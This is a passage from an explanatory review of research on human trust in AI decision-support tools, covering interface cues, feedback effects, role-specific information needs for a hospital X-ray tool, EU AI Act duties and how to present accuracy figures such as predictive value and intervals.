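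Hussain and colleagues interpret the early switching as automation bias, which may be too strong. The patients were invented, so no choice was provably wrong. The doctors had to choose between two treatments and could not ask for more information first, which they could do on a ward. Four of the six contradicted cases also concerned patients who would not have qualified for the trial, and a doctor has good reason to look beyond the trial for such a patient. But in the two cases where the trial did apply, 66% and 88% still switched.

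The labels on the screen may also have swayed doctors towards the model. The screen labelled the trial's results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which makes the predictions sound more relevant. Hussain and colleagues raise this possibility, but they used the same labels for everyone, so they cannot say how much difference the labels made. Of the 284 doctors invited, 32 took part. All were under 40 and 29 were still in training, so older specialists may well react differently.

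### Signals of authority in chatbots

Labels like "Patient Level" imply something about a system without claiming it outright. Chatbots are full of such signals. Kereopa-Yorke (2025), in *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability*, compared the earliest public version of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok) with the version available in March 2025, and looked at three kinds of feature that bear on authority:

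- Wording. Google's chatbot once opened with "I'm Bard, your creative and helpful collaborator", while ChatGPT opened with "What can I help with?" The Google line presents a colleague and the ChatGPT line presents something closer to a tool.
- Animation. Text that appears as if someone were typing it, and buttons marked "Think", suggest careful deliberation. Kereopa-Yorke writes that the answer is already complete before the typing effect begins, which is doubtful, because chatbots generally display text as they generate it.
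- Disclaimers. In 2022 ChatGPT's opening screen had a whole column headed "Limitations". By 2025 Grok had one line of small text below the input box, telling users to verify its outputs. In all the interfaces, warnings were smaller, paler and further from the centre than statements of what the chatbot could do.

Kereopa-Yorke concludes that companies have prioritized building trust over setting realistic expectations. The shrinking disclaimers are consistent with that, but the analysis describes designs and does not measure how users respond. A smaller warning might raise people's trust, or it might make no difference because few people read the large one. Later experiments on warning labels are relevant to this question. Interfaces also change quickly, and the ones analyzed are from early 2025.

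### Cues that did not change trust

Two experiments from 2026 did measure users, and their results are a reason for caution about interface cues. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, was called either "David" or a bot number, and wrote in either a friendly, human style or a stiff, procedural one. Neither trust in the chatbot's competence nor emotional trust differed significantly between the eight versions.

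The paper's abstract could easily give the opposite impression because it says that human-likeness increases trust, but that claim rests on a correlation. People who rated the chatbot as more human also said they trusted it more (correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust). They gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, straight after the conversation, and anyone who had enjoyed the conversation would probably have rated both higher. The correlation therefore does not show that a company can raise trust by making its chatbot seem more human.

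The experiment does not rule that out either, because the cues barely made the chatbot seem more human. The friendly style had the largest effect, raising human-likeness ratings by only 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, such a small change would raise trust in the chatbot's competence by about 0.06 points, and an experiment would need around 6,000 people to detect that reliably. So a photo, a first name and some small talk probably affect trust very little, but a far more convincing imitation of a person, such as a realistic voice, could have a larger effect.

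To test signals of ability, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users a Reddit page about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant added. For some users the assistant only summarised the post, and for others it also tagged topics and checked facts. Half of each group also saw a short panel explaining why the assistant had produced its output.

Of the people who saw three functions, 96% recalled more than one, and they rated the assistant as able to do more. But seeing three functions did not reliably raise their opinion of its intelligence, or their trust in its ability, honesty or goodwill. The explanatory panel had no reliable effect either. Its effect on trust in the assistant's goodwill came closest, but was significant only before correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects. With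 270 people, it would often miss an effect as small as that of stated accuracy after feedback in the speed-dating experiment.

These findings fit with the earlier speed-dating experiments, in which participants' trust changed after they read a claim about how often the system was right. The finance chatbot's photograph and the Reddit assistant's extra functions conveyed no such claim. The older finding that an author's photograph made readers trust a research article more does conflict with them, possibly because people have since grown used to friendly software. Both 2026 experiments measured trust only by questionnaire, after a single short encounter.

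### What people learn from using a system

In the study by Yin and colleagues, agreement with the model rose after the feedback screen in all ten groups (five stated accuracies crossed with two levels of pay), including the groups that had read 95% and then saw 80%. This fits better with people comparing the model's score to their own than to its stated accuracy. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model on the first 20 dates, so nearly everyone learned that it had done better than they had.

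So a vendor could have claimed 95% for a system that delivered 80% without being penalized in this experiment. But people who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% did not start trusting it more, even if they had scored below 55% themselves. A radiologist is also in a different position from someone guessing about speed dates. If the radiologist is right more often than the tool, comparing their own accuracy with the tool's should lower their trust. Yin and colleagues suggest having people try the task before they use a system, so that they know how good they are at it.

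People who see a system's individual successes and failures, rather than a score, give the failures more weight. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Yu and colleagues in which people worked with an automated quality monitor on a fictional factory line. Their trust settled at a level that matched the monitor's accuracy, but each failure affected it more than each success. Other researchers have found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it performs better than they do.

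Correcting the errors seems to lower trust further. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 images. One group only marked each result right or wrong. The other deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others and stayed at 80% for the rest.

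The researchers expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their corrections. Instead, the people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than the people who only marked results, whether or not it improved. Both groups had seen the same number of errors. Perhaps people remember an error better when they have to correct it than when they only mark it.

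In that study, only the people making corrections believed that the system was learning, so either the correcting or the belief could have lowered their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tested the two separately. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference, while correcting the boxes still lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The effect disappeared in two further experiments, in which people adjusted the list of words that a system had used to identify a text's topic, a task that is partly a matter of opinion.

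People also thought the system's accuracy was changing when it was constant. In the face-detection experiment, participants in every group thought it was getting worse, and in the text experiments they thought it was getting better. If the same is true in the hospital, a supervisor who hears from several radiologists that the X-ray tool has gotten worse should check the counts first. Radiologists who redraw the tool's outlines may also rate it lower than colleagues who only accept or reject them.

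### When presentation outweighs accuracy

Presentation matters most to people who have no other evidence about a system. The manager who approves the X-ray tool must decide before anyone in the hospital has used it. Like a participant who has read a figure of 95% but not yet reached the feedback screen, the manager has had no feedback on the tool, and will get none until after the purchase. The doctors in the cancer study were also using their model for the first time, and most of them switched treatment at once in five of the six cases where its survival curves contradicted the trial.

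Presentation can also affect trust more than experience does when people use a system every day but cannot easily see its errors. In its test, the X-ray tool was right on 900 of 1,000 images, but half of its 180 flags were false. A radiologist who judged it by its flags alone would think it was right 50% of the time. The ten diseased images it missed were scattered among 820 unflagged ones, so a radiologist would have to read 82 of those, on average, to find one miss. A radiologist who skims the unflagged images may never notice a miss, and would then have to rely on the vendor's claims about the errors that matter most.

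Accuracy affects trust more than presentation does when people see how often the system was right on their own cases and that count is far from the claimed accuracy. In the speed-dating experiments, a single screen was enough for this. These conditions are rare at work, though experiments can create them easily. A hospital could come closer by regularly checking a random sample of images, including unflagged ones, and telling radiologists and managers the sample size and how many images the tool got right. A sample of 20 images would be too small, because it would leave staff as unsure of the tool's accuracy as the speed-dating participants should have been.

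These findings concern presentation that makes a claim about performance. There is only weak evidence so far that friendliness, a human name or a longer list of functions can also change trust, at least as people report it. None of these experiments followed people for longer than a single session, so it is unknown how long a well-presented performance figure would keep influencing the trust of a radiologist who used the tool every day.

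## Finding out what each role needs to know

The radiologist who uses an X-ray tool and the manager who approves it need different facts about it. The tool was right on 900 of its 1,000 test images, which helps the manager compare it with a rival product. That result helps the radiologist much less, because they decide about one image at a time and would see the same 90% beside each one. So a hospital has to work out what each reader is trying to decide before it chooses which results to show them.

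### Five questions about each role

A hospital can start by answering five questions for each role:

1. What decision does this person make?
2. How much time do they have?
3. What can they actually do?
4. What does it cost if they trust the tool too much, and if they trust it too little?
5. What do they already know?

The next step is to identify, for each possible action, the fact that would make this person choose it over the others. Those facts belong on the display, and everything else can be one click away.

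The shift supervisor can let the tool run, go back to reading images in order of arrival, or call the vendor. It would help to compare the share of images the tool is flagging today with the hospital's usual share, and to know about any new scanner or software update. The test score from before the purchase does not help with this choice. If the share has doubled and the scanner is new, the supervisor has a reason to stop the tool, but if it has doubled during a flu outbreak, the tool may be working well.

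Developers should learn what each role needs to know by watching people work as well as by asking them, but they often skip the watching. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects on the safety of AI and robots in fields from farming to shipping. Only one, on an AI tool for the Welsh ambulance service, had used a method for studying the wider work in which the system would operate.

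Sometimes the analysis shows that a role needs information nobody has. A radiologist may need to know how the tool does on images from portable bedside machines, and the 1,000 test images may include none. The hospital then needs another test, because no display can supply the missing result. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, recommend starting an assurance case with users' requirements and then turning to the evidence.

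A published list of needs is useful for checking what people in each role say they need, but it is a poor substitute for asking them. *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, covers policymakers, regulators, executives, developers, frontline users and the people a system affects. Executives, for example, need to check that a system meets minimum standards and to explain their compliance to boards, regulators and staff. Frontline users need to know enough about a system's compliance "to have confidence using it". That seems too one-sided for a radiologist, who also needs to know when to doubt the tool, which they can't learn from a compliance record.

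### Four readers of the X-ray tool

The table answers the five questions for the hypothetical hospital. A real hospital should treat answers like these as guesses until it has checked them with its own staff.

| | Radiologist | Shift supervisor | Hospital manager | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accept the tool's result on this image? | Keep the tool running today? | Buy it, and for what work? | Do the evidence and controls meet the standard? |
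| Time | Seconds or minutes | Minutes, between other duties | Weeks | Days or weeks |
| Actions | Agree, overrule, ask a colleague | Continue, pause, call the vendor | Approve, refuse, limit the use, ask for a local trial | Pass, fail, ask for more evidence |
| Cost of too much trust | Missed disease or needless treatment | A badly ordered queue all day | Repeated errors for years | Other people rely on a wrong verdict |
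| Cost of too little trust | Ignoring a correct flag | Urgent images wait their turn | Patients lose a useful tool | A sound tool stays out of use |
| Already knows | How to read X-rays | What a normal day looks like | Budgets, staffing, legal duties | Standards and test methods, but not this hospital |
| Show | How often flagged and unflagged results are right, and the kinds of image on which the tool fails | Today's flag rate against the usual one, recent changes, whom to call | Results on local images as patients per month, approved use, what nobody has tested | All the counts, who set the correct answers, who chose the tests and which ones they left out |

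People looking at the same result can need different amounts of evidence, because their mistakes have different consequences. If the supervisor pauses a working tool for an afternoon, some urgent images wait longer, but the supervisor can reverse the decision the same day. A manager who signs a five-year contract has much less room to correct a mistake, and so has more reason to ask for evidence that takes weeks to gather.

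### Designers' guesses about doctors

Designers could save time by guessing what each role needs to know, and Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, tested how well that works. They built a neural network that estimates whether a heart failure patient will die within a year, and showed 14 doctors various sequences of evidence about it. The evidence included the data behind the model, its accuracy, how they had trained it, and simplified versions of its reasoning. The doctors rated their confidence in the model, and 30 computer scientists predicted how an average doctor would rate it.

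The computer scientists expected doctors to be most confident after seeing everything except the training method, but doctors rated four other sequences higher. For individual patients, doctors gained most from altering a patient's details and seeing how the risk score changed, and only a little from learning whether the patient had survived. The computer scientists predicted the reverse. More evidence did not always help, since the longest sequence about the model in general scored lower than some shorter ones.

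With 14 doctors spread over many sequences, none of these differences is statistically reliable, so Lahav and colleagues planned to recruit more people. Measuring confidence is also a problem, because a designer who aimed only for confidence would keep the sliders and drop the information on whether the patient survived, which is the one item that shows if the prediction was right. The researchers had also removed the kinds of evidence that three other doctors, asked beforehand, thought were unlikely to raise trust. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt designers' guesses about what will impress doctors, but little evidence about what doctors need.

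### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital about imaginary tools, such as an alarm for an approaching cardiac arrest. The clinicians wanted to know which of the patient's details had driven a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement, and what the model had not taken into account, such as part of the patient's history. They could accept a model that performed poorly in places if they understood why.

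The information doctors found useful depended on how urgent the case was and whether they were already using the tool. Some thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a difficult diagnosis, but they did not want this in an emergency. Accuracy figures mattered when doctors were deciding whether to start using a tool. After that, they cared more about whether it stayed accurate for their own patients. The same doctor may therefore need a test report in the first week and a running record of local results a year later.

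Those clinicians were imagining a tool, but *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors at a Singapore clinic who had used one. The AI marked each chest X-ray as normal or abnormal. Doctors could act on a normal result straight away, while abnormal X-rays went to a radiologist the same day. Radiologists eventually read every image.

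One doctor wanted to judge the AI like any other medical test, by its sensitivity (the share of abnormal images it catches), its specificity (the share of normal images it doesn't mark as abnormal) and its "gold standard" (the judgement that counts as the correct answer). A display for doctors should include all three, with sensitivity and specificity given for the setting the clinic uses. This clinic had lowered the score at which the AI calls an image abnormal from 0.15 to 0.10, so that it would miss fewer abnormal images. An earlier test at that setting had found a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%, and figures for the factory setting would have been misleading. The low specificity fits the doctors' complaint that the tool "overcalled", or marked too many images as abnormal. In ten weeks it marked 410 of 587 images as abnormal.

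People don't always ask for the information their decision requires. Another doctor remembered from a briefing that sensitivity was high, and said this reassured her that a normal result was probably right. But sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the tool catches. A doctor about to send a patient home needs to know what share of normal results are correct. In the earlier test that was 91.3%, so about nine in every hundred "normal" results were wrong, and the share depends on how common disease is among the patients. Asking which fact would change her action would have identified the measure she needed.

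The third of the five questions, about what people can do, also mattered. Doctors who were unsure of their own X-ray reading tended to wait for the radiologist whatever the AI found, so better figures about the AI would have changed little for them. Doctors who already acted on their own reading found the tool more useful.

Some of the doctors' trust did not come from figures. One found the tool more credible because "the whole institution has put weight behind it", and many assumed that somebody had tested it thoroughly. The clinic had validated it locally, so their trust was reasonable, but the same endorsement could have led them to trust a worse tool. One member of the research team had also overseen the programme's introduction, which may have made the doctors more polite about it.

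A patient's condition can change how much evidence the same clinician wants. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. For stable patients, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations, compared with 47% for patients who were getting worse and 44% for the critically ill.

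These answers concerned AI in general, and 61% of the respondents had never used it in their clinical work, so the fall cannot reflect errors they had seen in a particular system. They were probably thinking about how much harm a mistake would do, which is a sensible reason to want more evidence before acting but does not make the AI less accurate. For the hospital, this means that "radiologist" may be too broad a category, and that the five questions need separate answers for a routine check-up and a collapsed patient.

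### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Surveys record what professionals think they would do. In an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience judged 24 images of skin lesions. They rated each one on a scale from benign to malignant, saw a simulated AI's answer, and could then change their rating. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

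The dermatologists switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of about 10%. They kept a right answer despite the AI's wrong one in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of about 86%.

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have scored 79%. In the 1,953 cases where only the dermatologist or only the AI was right at first, the AI was right about 71% of the time. Showing dermatologists this record of past disagreements would give them a reason to look again when the AI disagreed with them. An overall accuracy figure of 80% gives them a less direct reason, because many people believe they are at least that accurate.

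Several features of the experiment probably affected these figures. The researchers counted any answer in the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who raised their rating of a malignant lesion from 30 to 50 after seeing the AI's answer did not count towards RAIR, despite taking some notice of the AI. The dermatologists also saw no patient history and no reasons for the AI's answer. The AI's mistakes occurred on random images, whereas real systems often fail on difficult ones, where a doctor is less likely to notice the mistake. RSR in a clinic could therefore be lower than 86%.

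More experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the AI less, but they were no more accurate than their junior colleagues when working alone. Job experience is therefore not a reliable way to tell who can safely ignore the tool.

Lay people seem to follow AI advice more readily than dermatologists do. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers judging hotel reviews had a RAIR of 30% when the AI gave no explanations. This was three times the dermatologists' RAIR, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. Küper and a colleague had earlier asked a general audience to match paintings to art periods, and those participants also took more correct advice than the dermatologists and kept fewer of their own correct answers. Küper and colleagues suggest expertise, higher stakes and lower trust as reasons, but the two studies don't show which of these explains the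 difference.

But professionals do not always resist. The doctors in Hussain and colleagues' cancer study mostly followed the model before they knew how good it was. They had no independent way to check a survival prediction for an invented patient, whereas a dermatologist can look at the lesion and form an opinion. So whether readers can check the output may matter more than whether they are professionals. The radiologist can check the X-ray tool's output, but the manager cannot.

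### Mathematical skill

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested how far people's knowledge of mathematics and machine learning protects them from wrong advice. They gave 175 adults a 22-question test of mathematics, logic and machine learning. The participants then told similar animals apart and judged which of two photographs showed more people, sometimes with a real model's recommendation. Short videos covered the model's training data, design, accuracy and particular prediction, and watching them was optional on some questions and required on others.

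People overruled only 29% of the wrong recommendations. They usually got such questions right when working alone, but their accuracy was about 36 percentage points lower with the wrong advice. The videos did not improve accuracy on these questions, and people tended to follow the model more on questions where they watched one. Among those who watched the accuracy video, how much they followed the model was unrelated to the accuracy the video reported, which ranged from 72% to 93%. For these people, being given a figure seems to have mattered more than how high it was.

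Mathematical skill made some difference. Among people with a middling knowledge of machine learning, those with stronger mathematics did better when the model was wrong on questions where they had to watch all the videos. On questions that gave only the recommendation, those with stronger and weaker mathematics did about equally well. Some of the videos showed that the model was close to undecided between two animals, which was a reason for caution. After watching, people with stronger mathematics tended to overrule the model more, while people with weaker mathematics tended to follow it more.

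Only a few of these differences were statistically significant, and the work is from 2020. But if the pattern holds, the same fact on the same screen can help one reader and mislead another. A hospital should also check what people know with a few questions, since self-ratings are not very reliable. Participants who scored low on machine learning had rated themselves almost evenly across the scale from "no knowledge" to "expert".

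### Tools that tailor the view

Assurance tools are beginning to account for these differences. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Every EU country must have a sandbox by August 2027. The software stores all test results in one database, and the person setting it up chooses which charts to show regulators, technical experts, lawyers, ethics experts and business owners. Reports can also be tailored to each role, though some sections are compulsory for everyone, so a public summary and a regulator's file can draw on the same evidence.

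Buscemi and colleagues used part of the software in a real sandbox, on an Italian start-up's chatbot for writing data protection assessments. In a first test, some malicious prompts got past the chatbot's restrictions. The company added safeguards, a second test showed an improvement, and the report became an appendix to the official one. The exercise showed that the database and the reports worked, but it did not test whether people in any role understood the view made for them better than a common one, or made better decisions with it.

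*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that distinguishes six roles, from leaders to affected communities, and sets out how much responsibility each has at every stage of a system's life. An assessor uses this to choose interview questions for each role, then grades both the process and the result.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems and interviewed six experts about it. One system, which tagged business documents, never went into use, partly because its makers had not consulted its intended users. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and one of its users wanted to know what happened to people after the model's decisions but had no way to find out. So interviews by role can uncover missing information. But the same user found some of the questions too far from their work to answer,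 and thought that people in need of housing might not understand them at all. Kim and colleagues did not test how different readers would use the finished report.

### What the EU AI Act requires

For high-risk systems, EU law will require some of this information. The AI Act calls the company that makes a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers clear instructions for use. These have to cover:

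- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, the measure behind that figure, and known circumstances that could reduce it
- known risks, including risks from foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people
- what input data it needs
- how to interpret its output, and the arrangements for human oversight
- maintenance, expected lifetime and record-keeping.

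Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

Article 13 matches the hospital manager's needs fairly well, and Article 14 is closer to those of the radiologist and the supervisor. But Article 14 is much harder to satisfy with a document. A provider can list the tool's limits on page 40 of a manual, and the radiologist may still not know them during a shift. Article 14 gives no method for checking that an overseer understands these limits, so a hospital that wants to check will need its own comprehension questions and drills.

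These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed most of the high-risk requirements (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Those requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would probably apply to the X-ray tool.

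### One view or several

Views tailored to each role suit the work better than a single view for everyone. A radiologist with a minute to spare has no time for the auditor's file, and the radiologist's screen doesn't contain enough evidence for an auditor to pass a system. In a study by Lahav and colleagues, the longest sequence of evidence did worse than shorter ones, which is weak evidence against showing everything to everyone.

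People who see different results may form conflicting views of the same system. Suppose the manager's page shows that the tool was right on 90% of its test images, and the radiologist's screen shows that half its flags were false. Both figures come from the same 1,000 images. When radiologists complain about the flags, the manager may think they are resisting a good tool, and the radiologists may think the vendor misled the hospital.

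Separate views can also leave no one responsible for a problem. CDEI described how developers may argue that executives are responsible for using a tool properly, while executives argue that developers are responsible for making it work. If a known weakness appears only on the developer's page, the manager can truthfully say they didn't know about it. Whoever chooses what each view shows can also leave out awkward results. Buscemi and colleagues recognise a similar problem in the choice of tests, so their software records the assessors' choices and prints them in the report.

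Showing everyone the same view would not guarantee agreement either. In the sandbox pilot, technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently. Such differences may be useful, since a lawyer might notice something an engineer missed, but only if the experts discuss them.

Every role should probably get the same small set of core information, plus details specific to that role. For the X-ray tool, every reader would see the approved use, the known weak spots and the four counts from the test (90 correct flags, 90 false flags, 10 missed cases and 810 images correctly left unflagged). Each reader could also open the other roles' views. The hospital can check whether this works by asking a radiologist, a supervisor and a manager the same few comprehension questions. If their answers differ, the views need to change before the tool goes into use.

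## Choosing and wording the numbers

Even if every reader gets the four counts from the X-ray tool's test, someone still has to choose the figure at the top of the page. The vendor would probably choose 90%, which is a correct answer to at least three questions about the tool. But 90% is not the probability that a flag is right, which is what a radiologist looking at one wants to know.

### The same tool where disease is rarer

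The tool's sensitivity (90 of 100 diseased images flagged), specificity (810 of 900 healthy images not flagged) and accuracy were all 90% in the test. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, was only 50%. Machine learning engineers call this measure precision. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a guidance workbook, lists it with sensitivity and specificity among the measures an organisation may need to report.

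In the test, 10% of patients had the disease. Suppose a clinic now uses the tool on a group of patients in which only 2% have it.

| Per 1,000 patients | Test | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 810 | 882 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 16% |

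The tool works as well as before, but a flag is much less likely to be right. False flags come from healthy patients, and the clinic has 49 healthy patients for every patient with the disease. A radiologist who remembered the 50% from the vendor's leaflet would think a flag was three times as likely to be right as it really is. Another, who noticed that more than four in five flags were false, might report the tool as faulty.

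If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the base rate (how common the disease is among the patients the tool is used on), the share of flags that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). For the clinic, that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. Accuracy is the same in both places only because this tool's sensitivity and specificity are equal.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same in the clinic as in the test, but they may not be. Clinic patients may have earlier, fainter disease than hospital patients, and the tool could miss more of it. The 16% is therefore a projection that the clinic should check on its own images.

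A vendor cannot know each buyer's base rate, but it can report how often flags would be right at several rates. For this tool, 8% of flags would be right at a base rate of 1%, 32% at 5% and 69% at 20%. The accuracy of "normal" results also depends on the base rate. In an earlier test of the AI used by the Singapore doctors in Kuang and colleagues' study, 91.3% of "normal" results were correct. The AI's sensitivity and specificity imply that about half the images in that test were abnormal. If one in ten patients had an abnormal X-ray, about 99% of that AI's "normal" results would be correct.

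### Counts against percentages

Few people can work out the 16% from the percentages on their own. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems of this kind in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). The students reasoned correctly on 16% of them when the facts came as percentages and on 46% when they came as counts, such as "20 of every 1,000 patients have the disease". Counts are easier because they already include the base rate, so the reader only has to compare 18 correct flags with 98 false ones.

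Counts alone are not enough. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled two decades of these experiments and estimated that people typically found the right answer 4% of the time with percentages and 24% of the time with counts. Most readers would still get the wrong answer from a display that gave only the counts, so the display should also give the result of the division: "At this clinic, about 1 flag in 6 is right."

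Counts are also hard to compare when their denominators differ. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment by Barilli and colleagues in which people rated how large a risk seemed on a seven-point scale. A risk of 1 in 100 averaged 3.5 and a risk of 1 in 900 averaged 3.1, although the first is nine times as large. Writing them as 9 in 900 and 1 in 900 at least makes the ratio easy to see.

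### How uncertain the test result is

The tool found 90 of the 100 diseased images, but it would probably have found a slightly different number in another 100. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true detection rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. Here it runs from about 83% to 94%.

The interval for overall accuracy is much narrower, 88% to 92%, because it is based on all 1,000 images. A vendor who reported that interval instead would make the tool's record on disease look more certain than it is, since only 100 of the images can be used to measure how much disease the tool misses.

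There are several ways to show the range, and each suits a different reader:

- The interval itself, "83% to 94%", is compact and easy to compare with a rival product's. Readers may take the ends as hard limits, or think that every value between them is equally likely.
- Words, such as "finds about nine in ten, though this could be somewhat lower", suit someone with a few seconds. People attach different numbers to "somewhat", so words alone are a poor basis for choosing between products.
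- Counts turn the range into patients: "Of 100 people with the disease, the tool would miss about 10, and possibly as many as 17."
- A dot plot might use 20 dots, each standing for a one-in-twenty chance, stacked above a scale of possible sensitivities. If the hospital's minimum is 85%, the manager counts the dots below it (here about two) and sees a chance of roughly one in ten that the tool falls short.

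I would expect the manager to get most from the dot plot, because the decision is whether the tool clears a minimum.

Every version of the interval allows for the luck of which images were in the test, but not for a new scanner or a different kind of patient. Many test results come without an interval at all. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), in which only 16% had involved any statistical testing of the benchmark's properties.

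### Comparing accuracy with something familiar

Comparing a percentage with something people know can also make it meaningful, but this has had mixed results in research on medical risk. In Barilli and colleagues' experiment, comparing two risks to drawing a red ball from a jar lowered people's ratings of both by a full point and left the gap between the ratings unchanged. People felt safer but were no better at telling the risks apart. Galesic and colleagues used more familiar comparisons, such as a car alarm's protection against theft, and people solved some medical problems better.

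He and colleagues tested the idea on AI advice. They asked 281 people to decide ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the 75% figure with a comparison: about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast, as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or as punctual as French trains.

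Neither the percentage nor the comparisons changed how appropriately people relied on the system. The 75% figure alone made no difference, which fits the speed-dating experiments, where figures of 60% and 70% had little effect. But the comparisons seem to have made people's decisions somewhat less accurate. People who read a comparison got 48% of their final decisions right, against 54% for people given only the advice and 55% for people given the percentage. The system was right on seven of the ten cases by the researchers' count, though their account of how they picked the cases implies six. Either way, copying its advice every time would have beaten all three groups.

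Participants' comments help explain this. One had no idea how punctual French trains were. Another never trusted the forecast and so distrusted the system. A comparison can lead readers to judge the system by their feelings about something else, which may have nothing to do with the 75% figure. Participants who knew the subject of the comparison well said they understood the system better, but they did not rely on it more appropriately. He and colleagues suspect that participants overrated their own ability at the task. In a small pilot without advice, people were right only 43% of the time.

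A second experiment, in which 248 people each saw comparisons from all three subjects, also found no improvement in reliance. Every participant in both experiments read about a 75% system, so neither experiment tested whether comparisons help people tell a 75% system from a 95% one, which might be their best use.

### Averages, groups and worst cases

An accurate average can mislead when results differ between groups. Suppose 80 of the 100 diseased patients in the X-ray test were under 75, and the tool found 76 of them (95%) but only 14 of the 20 older patients (70%). The overall rate of 90% is correct, but a ward for elderly patients should not plan around it.

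Small groups give uncertain results, so the group figures need intervals even more than the average does. The intervals here run from 88% to 98% for the younger patients and from 48% to 85% for the older ones. They do not overlap, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference, provided the testers had planned to compare these two groups.

Publishing only the worst group's score can make a tool look worse than it is. If a tool finds 90% of disease in every group and is tested on ten groups of ten diseased patients each, then about half the time at least one group will score 70% or lower by chance alone. A vendor that tested more groups would tend to report a lower worst score than one that tested fewer, although its product might be better. So a worst-case score is hard to interpret without the number of groups and the size of each.

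An average can also hide differences between scores for different kinds of behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran ten AI models through 48,540 simulated conversations with teenagers and adults. The models did what experts wanted in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harms the experts had identified in only 53.1%. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would care much more about the second number. An AI judge did the scoring, and it agreed with most of the experts on about five in six of the cases they reviewed. A difference of a few points would therefore mean little, but this gap is more than 15 points.

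People may carry some of their opinion of an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with a different accuracy on each. For every 10 points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, their estimates moved towards the AI's real accuracy at only about half the rate that the evidence justified. These results are a reason to give a separate score for each task when the task changes, though the experiment did not test whether doing so would help.

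### Better than what?

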